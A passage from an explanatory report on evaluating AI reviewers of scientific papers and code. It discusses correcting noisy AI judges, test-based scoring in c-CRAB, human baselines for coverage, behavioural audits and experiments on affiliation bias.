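Correcting the total requires two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the judge recognises, which was 61 out of 70 for GPT-5.4, or 0.871. Specificity is the share of non-matches that it correctly rejects, which was 91 out of 94, or 0.968. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the rate that a judge reports combines the true matches it catches with the false ones it adds:

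observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for AI judges in general. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 reported a match for 6.0% of the pairs in which the two items came from different human reviewers. The formula gives (0.060 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 3.3%. (The published figure is 3.4%, presumably because of rounding.)

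Among 1,000 such pairs, 33 truly match. The judge correctly reports 29 of these, but it also reports a match for about 31 of the other 967, so more than half of the matches it reports are false.

The correction makes little difference when matches are common. For pairs of items from two different AI reviewers, the judge's match rate was 20.7% and the corrected rate is 20.9%, because the missed matches and the false ones almost cancel out. AI reviewers agree with each other about six times as often as humans do after the correction, compared with three and a half times before it.

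The corrected figure is still rough because the specificity rests on just three mistakes in 94 pairs. If the judge had made six, false matches alone could explain the whole 6%, and the estimate would fall to zero. Kim and colleagues allow for this uncertainty, and their 95% confidence interval for human pairs runs from 0 to 7.7%. Their hand-labelled set also contained no pairs of two human items, so they had to assume that the judge is equally accurate on those. However, 27 of the 94 non-matching pairs in that set had the same target, a much higher proportion than among real pairs of human items. Such pairs are probably harder to judge, so the judge may make fewer false matches in practice.

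The formula is of little use with a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity were 0.6 and specificity 0.5, the denominator would be 0.1, and a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate would become a ten-point error in the estimate.

The judge's error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) raises this problem for judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions. It also affects coverage, which counts review items, because each item has many chances to match. With a specificity of 0.968 per pair, an item with no true counterpart would get at least one false match about 25% of the time when compared with nine others (1 − 0.968^9). Kim and colleagues measured the judge's errors on pairs, so their corrected figures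 are less reliable for coverage than for pairs.

### Turning comments into tests

Reviews of code can be scored without comparing texts. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' benchmark, c-CRAB, turns human comments into small programs that test whether the problem is fixed.

The team began with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. GPT-5.2 discarded comments that no test could check, such as thanks and requests for clarification, and wrote tests for the rest. Each test had to fail on the code the reviewer saw and pass on the later version that addressed the comment. A coding agent then tried to fix the code using each human comment, without seeing the test. The team kept only the comments that led the agent to a fix that passed the test. That left 234 comments, each with a test, from 184 pull requests.

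The same coding agent revises the original code by following the AI reviewer's comments, and the tests then run on the revised code. If a test passes, the AI reviewer gets credit for finding the human concern that the test checks for. The revision based on Codex's comment on the Telegram function passes, even though the comment scored zero on BLEU.

| AI reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed | All tests passed |
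|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Between them, the four passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues discarded every human comment that did not lead to a passing fix, which is the only reason they list human reviewers at 100%. A second human reviewer who hadn't seen the first one's comments would score lower.

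Behavioural tests run the code and check what it does. Structural tests, which make up 192 of the 234 tests, look for particular names or patterns in the code. Codex wrote a quarter as many comments as Claude Code but tied with it on the behavioural tests, so all of Claude Code's lead comes from the structural ones. The tie may be luck, since there are only 42 behavioural tests, but it is a reason to check what the structural tests reward.

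One of them comes from the software project PostHog. A programmer had added a field for a list of column names, storing each name as a `CharField` with a maximum of 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit, because somebody might enter three 60-character names and run out of space. Claude Code also objected to the limit, warning that long names might be cut off or fail to save. It suggested raising the limit to 400 characters, as in a similar field, or documenting it. An AI judge decided that the two comments raised the same concern, but Claude Code failed because the test requires the word `TextField` in the code.

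Zhang, Ruan and colleagues count this as a success for their method. They argue that agreeing with a reviewer includes agreeing on a good fix, and that raising the limit to 400 only postpones the problem. Their point about the fix is reasonable, but a coding agent that removed the limit in some other way would also fail the test.

The human comment is questionable too. In the line of code the paper prints, the 200-character limit applies to each name separately, so three 60-character names would fit. Claude Code's comment, which is about a single very long name, describes the limit more accurately. A `TextField` may still be the better choice, but the reviewer's reason for it seems wrong.

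The comment recorded what one reviewer wanted, and the test holds every other reviewer to it. OpenAI describes the same problem in evaluations of AI programmers, where tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because someone wrote them to validate one specific change. A fairer test would save a 500-character name and check that it comes back intact. Claude Code's suggested limit of 400 would still fail, but any fix that removed the limit would pass.

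Two of the researchers checked 50 of the tests against the original comments and agreed 84% of the time. Some of the remaining tests covered only part of the comment, and others were too closely tied to one way of writing the code. A low score on c-CRAB therefore shows that an AI reviewer's comments rarely lead to the changes the human reviewers wanted, not that the comments are bad. The researchers judged most of a small sample of the AI comments useful.

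### What a second human would score

In Kim and colleagues' study, one AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's items on average, while another human reviewer of the same paper covered 25.8%. Missing nearly three quarters of what a human reviewer said is therefore not enough to show that an AI reviewer failed.

| Who covers one human reviewer's items | Same target | Same target and criticism |
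|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

The human figure is consistent with the low rate of matching pairs. If each pair has a 3.4% chance of matching and the other reviewer wrote 8.8 items, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.966^8.8, or about 26%. The AI reviewers wrote 4.2 items on average, so they reached the same coverage with about half as many items.

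The first column is much higher for AI reviewers than for humans, while the second is about the same for both. AI reviewers often comment on the same part of a paper as a human but criticise something different about it. A loose judge that accepted any two comments about the same figure as a match would rate AI reviewers far above human ones, whereas a strict judge rates them about equal.

AI reviewers cover important human comments more often than others, a difference that an overall coverage rate doesn't show. Where the experts had rated a human item as correct, significant and well supported, one AI reviewer covered it 36.3% of the time and three together covered it 59.2% of the time. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 similarly covered 46% of the human concerns that a language model had classed as essential, 34% of the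 recommended ones and 12% of the minor ones.

Researchers usually obtain a human baseline by leave-one-out comparison. If a paper has three reviewers, the researcher sets aside the first and scores that person's comments against those of the other two, then scores the AI reviewer's comments against the same two. Repeating this with each reviewer set aside in turn, and averaging, gives human and AI scores that are directly comparable. Scoring the AI reviewer against all three would be unfair, because three reviewers make more complaints than two, which gives each AI comment more chances to match. *CoCoReviewBench* uses a simpler version, setting aside one reviewer at random, to produce the human row in its table.

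The baseline varies with the venue. Fichtl and colleagues compared reviews of 50 submissions to ICLR and 31 papers in *Nature Communications*:

| Coverage of the human reviewers' weaknesses | ICLR | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 33% |
| Held-out human reviewer | 27% | 14% |

GPT-5's coverage was lower for natural science than for machine learning, but the human reviewers' coverage fell even more steeply. The difference may therefore come from the papers or from how the journal's reviewers write, rather than from GPT-5 being worse at reviewing natural science.

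GPT-5 leads the humans mostly because it raises more concerns, a median of 36 per review compared with their 11. Fichtl and colleagues corrected for this by choosing only as many of the weaknesses the AI reviewer listed as an average human had listed for that paper, then averaging the coverage over every possible choice. After this correction, GPT-5's coverage was about the same as the humans'.

This correction may be too harsh, because it assumes the AI reviewer can't tell its best comments from its worst. If only one of 36 comments matches a human concern, a random choice of 11 keeps it 31% of the time. A model told to give its 11 most important comments might well include it. Setting a limit before the model writes, as Kim and colleagues did, tests that ability directly.

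A low score can be misleading without a baseline. In Kumar's study, eight models given only a summary and the changed lines found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Kumar concludes that AI code review is "far below human expert performance", but supporting that conclusion would require knowing what share of those issues a second engineer would have raised independently. Kim and colleagues' result shows that this share could be around a quarter, at least for scientific papers.

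Coverage figures from different studies can't be compared to tell which system reviews better, because the studies differ in the number of comments per paper and in what they count as a match. Wu's 85% came from about 94 comments per paper and included partial matches, while Kim and colleagues' 27.1% came from about four comments and a strict definition of a match.

Leave-one-out comparison also works for overall scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how close a reviewer's score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores on 504 ICLR submissions, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and the held-out humans 0.835, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell below the humans. However, as with OpenReviewer's recommendations, a model can beat the human baseline without much insight by staying near the middle of the scale.

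### Rejecting code that the project had accepted

Even perfect work may not get a perfect score from human judges. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measured this for code changes in March 2026. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would merge a set of changes, most of them written by AI. The set also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who did not know who had written each change, approved only 68% of those 47.

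METR therefore divides every approval rate by 68%. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, METR reports 50%, because the model's changes were approved half as often as previously merged ones. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers thought the previously merged changes were 90% of the way to being acceptable.

The 68% ceiling won't apply to every test. With 47 changes, chance alone could move the figure by about 13 points in either direction. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and a project's standards may have changed since the original decision. Still, an AI reviewer that agreed with METR's maintainers would be marked wrong on about a third of these changes if it were scored against the original decisions.

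### What to do with disagreement

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LAURA*, give AI comments that match nothing a label of their own. LAURA is a system that helps a language model review code by supplying the pull request's description, more of the surrounding code, and comments on similar changes. Four experienced developers compared its comments on 384 code changes with the human ones, using four labels:

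| Label | Relation to the human comment | LAURA with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | CodeReviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Full match, or an equivalent solution | 20.0% | 15.4% | 3.4% |
| Helpful | Partial match | 22.2% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| Uncertain | No overlap, but no error or conflict | 57.0% | 68.0% | 80.7% |
| Misleading | Contradicts the human comment, or is wrong, irrelevant or empty | 0.8% | 1.3% | 9.1% |

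*LAURA* reports the first two rows together as the share of comments that are at least helpful, which is 42.2% for the full system with GPT-4o. This is a minimum, and the share would be 99.2% if every uncertain comment turned out to be useful. The range is wide because we can learn little from the human comments about whether the uncertain ones are useful. The models are old, but the labels would work just as well for current ones.

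The "misleading" label is less cautious, because applying it means assuming that the human was right. An AI reviewer that correctly said the X-ray paper had reported the missed cases would contradict reviewer 2 and count as misleading. When an AI comment conflicts with a human one, someone should check both before deciding which is wrong.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rating*, are concerned with a different kind of disagreement, between the human reviewers themselves. They think it is impractical to expect an AI reviewer to cover everything that a whole panel says. Their "Max-Recall" strategy calculates coverage separately for each human reviewer and keeps the highest result:

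Max-Recall = the largest, over all reviewers of the paper, of (that reviewer's comments that match an AI comment ÷ all that reviewer's comments)

Max-Recall suits a developer who wants an AI reviewer to resemble one plausible human rather than a mixture of several. But an AI reviewer can easily score high by matching a human reviewer who said little. In the X-ray example, reviewer 2's only complaint was the false one about missed cases. An AI reviewer that made only that complaint would get a Max-Recall of 100%, while one that mentioned only the shared patients would get zero.

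Taking the highest of several results also raises the score by luck. Suppose three reviewers each make four comments, and an AI reviewer has a 25% chance of matching each one independently. Its ordinary coverage would average 25%, but its Max-Recall would average 43%, or 51% with five reviewers. In *Beyond Rating*, GPT-5.2 scored 42% for weaknesses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46%, but the results table has no human figure for comparison. A leave-one-out version of Max-Recall would provide one, if the AI reviewer were scored against the same remaining reviewers as the human.

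Max-Recall is meant to allow for disagreement among experts, but *Beyond Rating* leaves little of it in the dataset, because it excludes papers whose scores varied widely and reviews by people who were unsure of their judgments. Max-Recall also allows only for comments that an AI reviewer leaves out. Any comment the AI makes that has no human counterpart still lowers its precision, which was 19% for GPT-5.2 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

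Among the general-purpose models tested, those with higher Max-Recall for weaknesses also predicted the reviewers' scores more accurately (Max-Recall had a correlation of −0.78 with the size of the error). *Beyond Rating* concludes that systems for checking papers before submission should prioritize looking for what human reviewers look for over encouraging divergent thinking. That advice is sensible for predicting reviewers' verdicts, but not for telling authors what is wrong with their paper.

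## Comparing AI and human reviewing behaviour

An AI reviewer with 30% coverage missed most of the human comments, but the coverage figure doesn't show whether it missed them at random or ignored one kind of problem altogether. Developers can look for such patterns with a behavioural audit, which compares what AI and human reviewers tend to write and doesn't require any of their comments to match.

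### How to run a behavioural audit

An audit has four steps:

1. Choose the features to compare, such as the topics of the criticisms, their severity, how specific they are, their tone, and the scores.
2. Measure these features in human reviews, including how much one person's reviews differ from another's.
3. Measure the same features in the AI reviewer's reviews of the same papers or code changes.
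4. For each difference, check separately whether it is a fault.

Experts' complaints about AI reviewers are a good source of features to compare. Kim and colleagues sorted these complaints into 16 categories. An auditor who compares several AI reviewers should also measure how much they differ from each other, because AI reviewers repeat each other much more than people do. In that study, 20.9% of item pairs from AI reviewers matched, against 3.4% for humans.

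Suppose that two people and an AI reviewer each review the same four invented papers. The people's average scores for the papers are 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the AI reviewer gives exactly those scores. Each reviewer makes 20 criticisms in total:

| Topic | Person A | Person B | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Clarity | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Novelty | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Reproducibility | 2 | 3 | 6 |

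Clarity makes up 27.5% of the two human reviewers' criticisms but only 5% of the AI reviewer's, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. Reproducibility makes up a larger share of the AI reviewer's criticisms, by 17.5 points. The human reviewers differ from each other by at most 5 points on any topic, so the AI reviewer stands out, though a real audit would need many more comments to rule out chance.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, combine the gaps into one number, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

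divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*) + ½ Σ *H* log₂(*H*/*Q*)

*P* is a topic's share of the AI criticisms, *H* is its share of the human criticisms, *Q* is the average of the two, and the sums run over all topics. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the reviewers have no topic in common. In the example, the result is about 0.09 between the AI reviewer and the people, ten times the 0.009 between the two people.

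Li, Xiong and colleagues compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. GPT-5.4's scores for ICLR papers were only about half a point below the human average, but the share of its criticisms that concerned clarity was 15 percentage points lower. Nearly all the models criticised clarity proportionally less often than the human reviewers did, and several criticised reproducibility proportionally more often.

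An AI reviewer can devote a smaller share of its criticisms to a topic than a human reviewer does and still make more criticisms about it. If a person makes six criticisms, two of them about clarity, and an AI reviewer makes 20, three of them about clarity, then clarity accounts for 33% of the person's criticisms but only 15% of the AI's. An audit should therefore report both the number and the share of criticisms on each topic.

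*CoCoReviewBench* reports that AI comments fall below human ones most consistently when they address a paper's clarity, but its reference is also human comments, so it is unclear whether this gap is a fault. A language model may follow a paragraph that would confuse most readers, and so miss a real problem. But some human reviewers may complain about the writing because that is easier than checking a proof. An auditor could find out by giving new readers the passages that only humans criticised and testing whether they understand them.

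The third step is difficult with public records because AI and human reviewers often comment on different things. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the opening comments of 278,790 discussions on GitHub. More than 95% of the AI comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect, whereas people also asked questions, discussed tests and explained how things worked. But they counted each discussion only under whoever commented first. If teams let an AI reviewer catch routine defects and leave the rest to people, some of the difference comes from how they divide the work.

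### PRAIB: 11,000 reviews of 1,000 papers

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, ran a large audit on ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. Five models wrote 11,000 reviews of 1,000 papers, using at least two prompts each, and the researchers compared them with 3,910 human reviews. These are the results for the longer of the two main prompts:

| | Length in tokens | Reading ease | References to parts of the paper | Reviews that engage with mathematics | Agreement on scores (ICLR / NeurIPS) |
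|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 532 | 39.1 | 2.26 | 42.7% | 0.34 / 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 1,449 | 21.3 | 2.47 | 75.8% | 0.36 / 0.26 |
| OpenReviewer | 678 | 38.3 | 2.77 | 40.3% | 0.32 / 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,120 | 20.1 | 4.96 | 68.6% | 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 898 | 15.0 | 0.74 | 32.9% | 0.21 / 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 637 | 13.7 | 0.84 | 28.6% | 0.14 / 0.12 |

Reading ease depends on the length of sentences and words, and a higher score means easier text. The next column counts mentions of figures, tables, equations and the like. This is a very rough measure of specificity, since its correlation with another model's ratings of the comments' specificity was only 0.39 for AI reviews and 0.30 for human ones. A review counts as engaging with mathematics if it discusses a particular equation or formal result.

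The last column is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

The human row gives the agreement (alpha) among a paper's own reviewers, and each model's row gives the agreement after that model joins them as an extra reviewer. Another typical human would leave alpha about the same, so a large fall means the model disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other. DeepSeek-V3 more than halved agreement at ICLR. GPT-5 raised agreement slightly in eight of the ten conference years and lowered it by 0.001 in the other two.

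GPT-5 scored papers as consistently as a human reviewer, but its reviews were 2.7 times as long, harder to read and much more mathematical. When the human reviewer had not engaged with a paper's mathematics, GPT-5 still did so about two thirds of the time. That could be a strength or a waste of the authors' time, but Żurawicki and colleagues can't tell which from their data because they did not assess whether the mathematical comments were right.

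Every model in the study also gave higher confidence ratings than the median human reviewer. People rated their confidence at 3 or less out of 5 in 42% of reviews, compared with 3% for GPT-5 under the longer prompt. GPT-5's higher confidence would be a fault if its confident judgements were no more reliable than people's hesitant ones, which again needs a separate test.

The prompt strongly affected scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave 59% of papers an 8 under the longer prompt and 93% under the shorter one, while only about 10% of human scores were 8s. GPT-5 was the only model whose scores under the two prompts agreed meaningfully. An audit result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, so a developer who changes the prompt should repeat the audit.

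The human baseline also changes over time. The average reading ease of ICLR reviews fell from 43.6 in the years up to 2018 to 34.3 in 2025, and Żurawicki and colleagues suspect this is largely because reviewers use language models. The same AI reviewer would therefore look more human when compared with the 2025 reviews than with the older ones.

*PRAIB* treats similarity to human reviewing habits as part of what makes a review good. OpenReviewer does very well by that standard, as one would expect of a model trained to imitate reviewers, and its distribution of scores was also the closest to that of human reviewers. But a developer who wants to advise authors shouldn't cut back GPT-5's mathematical comments just because human reviewers write fewer of them.

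The study's coverage figures don't support the abstract's claim that models "frequently overlook" weaknesses that humans noted. GPT-5 covered 93% of these weaknesses, and even DeepSeek-V3 covered 70%. These figures are surprisingly high, and they come from a fairly small AI judge, Gemma 3 12B, which was also one of the models tested. The study gives no coverage figure for human reviewers to compare them with, so they don't show whether the models overlook a lot or a little.

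### Reviewing the files that instruct coding agents

In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou sorted comments on agents' instruction files into 16 kinds of concern. The people doing the sorting did not know whether a human or an AI reviewer had written each comment, which is a good precaution in any audit. Five of the kinds show the contrast:

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
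|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule or file is unjustified | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The file contradicts itself or the project | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Structure and formatting | 2.8% | 19.0% |

The paper's introduction gives 24.6% and 5.4% as the combined shares for missing content and factual correctness, but its table shows that these figures cover missing content alone.

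These are shares of all comments, including approvals and summaries that raised no concern, which were more common among the AI comments. Among comments that raised a concern, about 33% of the human comments and 9% of the AI comments were about missing content, so the approvals and summaries don't explain the gap.

Many of these comments came from pull requests that only humans or only AI reviewers had examined. To compare humans and AI on the same changes, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,962 human concerns from 468 pull requests. Two people checked each concern against the project, the discussion and what the author did next. Three AI reviewers with access to the whole project then examined 446 of the pull requests, which contained 1,912 of the concerns.

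| AI reviewer | Model | Human concerns recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 (3.9%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |

The paper says it left out "the remaining 12" pull requests because nobody could reconstruct them, but 468 minus 446 is 22. The error makes little difference to the result, since the missing pull requests account for only 50 concerns.

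Together, the three AI reviewers recovered 6.9% of the concerns. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to the concerns that most need human judgement and can't replace human attention on these files. The low coverage is strong evidence that the AI reviewers focused on different things from the human reviewers. It doesn't show that their other comments were worthless, because the benchmark doesn't count valid concerns that no human raised. The researchers acknowledge this and leave the accuracy of the other comments to future work.

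The benchmark also has no human baseline. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific papers, a second human reviewer covered about a quarter of the first one's items. If the overlap between human reviewers of instruction files were anywhere near that, the AI reviewers would be far behind, but nobody has measured it.

Some of the gap may come from the task rather than a lack of ability. The AI reviewers ran their standard review on each pull request, and 69% of the pull requests in the wider collection also changed other files, usually including code, so the reviewers probably spent some of their effort on those files. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters, and the researchers attribute its last place to a lack of engagement. Asking the same models directly what an instruction file leaves out would better test whether they can find such omissions.

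Still, some of the missed concerns were substantive. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that the AI reviewers caught. Both rates are high partly because the researchers used authors' actions as one sign that a concern was valid, but that doesn't obviously explain the gap.

AI comments with no human counterpart need checking one by one. In one case, a human pointed out that an instruction file referred to a folder that didn't exist. OpenCode clearly erred by praising the folder structure. The paper's example of a fabricated fact is less convincing. A human had confirmed that Java 21 was the latest version with long-term support, but Codex and Claude Code both said it was Java 25 and told the author to update the file. The paper calls Java 25 an invented version, but it is a real long-term-support release from September 2025.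 The AI reviewers probably made the mistake of judging an older file by newer facts, rather than fabricating a version.

### Biases that people and AI share

Comparing an AI reviewer with people can't reveal a bias that they share. Suppose that both give higher scores to authors from famous universities:

human score = quality of the paper + *h* × prestige

AI score = quality of the paper + *a* × prestige

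The difference between the scores is (*a* − *h*) × prestige. If the two biases are equally strong (*a* = *h*), the difference is zero and the AI reviewer appears unbiased.

An auditor can test an AI reviewer for bias by changing one feature that should be irrelevant and keeping everything else the same. For example, the auditor could submit the same paper under the name of a famous university and then under that of an obscure one, and compare the scores and criticisms. Since the paper's quality hasn't changed, any systematic difference in the scores comes from the AI reviewer's response to the university's name, whatever human reviewers do. A model's reviews can vary from one run to the next, so the auditor should also submit each version several times to see how much the reviews change by chance.

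*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 ICLR papers, varying the authors' affiliation between eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers higher under the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons, higher under the lower-ranked one in 7.4%, and the same in the rest. One model's review included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

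Whole-number scores can hide a preference, because a model may give a 6 both times but have come closer to a 7 in one of them. For the models that made it possible, the researchers also averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each:

soft rating = Σ score × probability of that score

Ministral 8B's whole-number scores for accepted papers favoured the highly ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%. With soft ratings, the figures were 68.6% and 26.6%. Because a difference of 0.01 is enough to count, these percentages measure how consistent the preference was, not how large it was.

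Some of the effect could also be a reaction to the author's name or country rather than the university's prestige. In the experiment, authors' names matched the country of their university, and four of the lower-ranked universities were in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, while none of the highly ranked ones were in those countries.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by pairing Harvard and Stanford with less prestigious universities in the same states and varying the names independently. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a reviewer, scored papers from the less prestigious universities 0.6% lower and recommended rejecting them in 7.2% of cases, compared with 6.7% for papers from Harvard and Stanford. These effects are small. The study collected 402,500 responses, but they cover only ten papers, all already published in the journal *PNAS*, and prestige might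 matter more for borderline submissions.

Howell and colleagues also found that removing the authors' names does not always make a paper anonymous. GPT-4o-mini could still identify who had really written six of the ten papers, so the researchers changed the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

Current models also favour famous authors. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 600 ICLR papers and changed only the description of the author, from a little-known researcher to a famous one with over 100,000 citations. All the models except GPT-5.6-sol raised their scores by between 0.2 and 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, including 0.5 for Claude Opus 5. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study reports two different average gaps, 0.32 and 0.18, for what appears to be the same prompt and the same parts of the ICLR papers.

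Human reviewers at the same conference probably share this bias. Zhao and colleagues found that human scores rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions, and rose more steeply when a public preprint could have revealed who the authors were. Across the full range of prestige, the extra rise was at most about 0.19 points. But authors who post preprints differ from those who don't, so this evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with AI reviewers.

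A test may find no bias because the AI reviewer's scores hardly vary, even between good and bad papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) changed the affiliations on 165 ICLR papers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.44 with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 with obscure ones and 7.43 with none. However, when it read only the text, its average scores for clearly rejected, borderline and clearly accepted papers all lay between 7.0 and 7.2, while the human averages were 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. Another possible reason for the similar scores across affiliations is that the obscure universities were fictitious, so the model could not have learned anything about their reputations.

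Swapping affiliations tests for only one bias at a time, and it can't find a flaw that every reviewer overlooks. If neither the human reviewers nor the AI reviewer notices the shared patients in the X-ray paper, changing the university won't reveal this weakness, but planting similar errors in other papers might.

People can disagree about whether a reviewer is at fault when a swap changes its score. Howell and colleagues argue that it is, because an affiliation adds no information when the text is identical. But a reviewer can't see everything about a study, and might reasonably use the authors' record to guess how carefully they did the parts the paper doesn't show. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found that area chairs accepted borderline papers less often when no author came from a top-25 institution, even with the same reviewer scores. If the chairs had held those papers to a higher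 standard, the accepted ones should have done better later, but the study found no sign of this. This result is compatible with chairs using prestige as an accurate guide to quality, but doesn't prove it, because prestige also influences several of the study's measures of later success.

Whether reviewers may judge a paper by its authors' university depends on the reviewing standard. ICLR hides authors' names from its reviewers, so an AI reviewer that scores ICLR papers this way breaks the conference's rules even if its guesses are good.

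## Judging comments on their merits

An audit can show that an AI reviewer differs from people, but someone still has to decide which of its comments are good. A developer with a normative target can write down what makes a comment good and have experts in the subject rate human and AI comments by the same rules. At least two experts should rate some of the same comments, so that the developer can measure how far they agree. The ratings fill in the "valid" field that an archive of reviews leaves blank.

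### Choosing the criteria

Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, ask how useful a comment is to a paper's authors. Their dataset, RevUtil, scores comments from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Actionability: how concrete the advice is, and how easily the authors can turn it into changes.
- Grounding and specificity: how clearly the comment identifies a part of the paper and what needs to improve there.
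- Verifiability: how well the reviewer supports any claim with reasoning, common knowledge or references.
- Helpfulness: the comment's overall value to the authors, taking the other three criteria into account.

The team wrote a definition for every score on each scale. In trial rounds, 48 people labelled comments that two of the researchers had already labelled, and the team hired the two people whose labels best matched the researchers' labels. These two and one of the researchers then each rated 1,430 comments. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.61 for actionability, 0.51 for helpfulness, 0.50 for verifiability and 0.44 for grounding. Hiring raters who agree with the researchers makes the ratings more consistent, but it also makes the ratings reflect the researchers' own standard.

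None of the four criteria covers whether the comment is true. Reviewer 2 of the X-ray paper might have written, "Section 4 doesn't report missed cases. Please add them to the results table, because doctors need to know the risk." That comment is specific, easy to act on and supported by a reason, so it could score well even though the appendix already reports the missed cases. The criteria suit Sadallah and colleagues' purpose of helping reviewers improve their drafts, but a developer who wants to advise authors also has to check correctness.

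### 2,960 comments rated by 45 scientists

In Kim and colleagues' study, the rater first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated, and only then whether it was significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not worth including. This order prevented false criticisms from getting credit for sounding important. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, the rater also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

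The 45 scientists, including 23 faculty members and nine PhD students, rated reviews of 82 papers in their own subfields. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct items (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
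| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

An item counted as good on all three criteria if it was correct, had enough evidence and reached the highest level of significance. The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct items were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant.

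The limit of five items per AI review explains part of this result, since the human reviewers could list as many as they liked, including typos. A person limited to five items would probably leave out the typos too.

Although a higher proportion of GPT-5.2's items were good, the best human reviewers produced more good items in total. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to items from the top-rated humans and 259 to items from GPT-5.2. This difference may be why GPT-5.2 did less well when the scientists compared whole reviews. They judged its review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases.

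### How far the scientists agreed

For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently rated the same 908 items.

| Question | Same answer | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The last two columns both correct for agreement by chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

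Kappa and AC1 give very different results because they estimate chance agreement differently. If each rater calls a share *p* of the items correct, chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)² under kappa and 2*p*(1 − *p*) under AC1. The published figures imply that *p* was about 0.89, which makes chance agreement about 0.80 for kappa and 0.20 for AC1.

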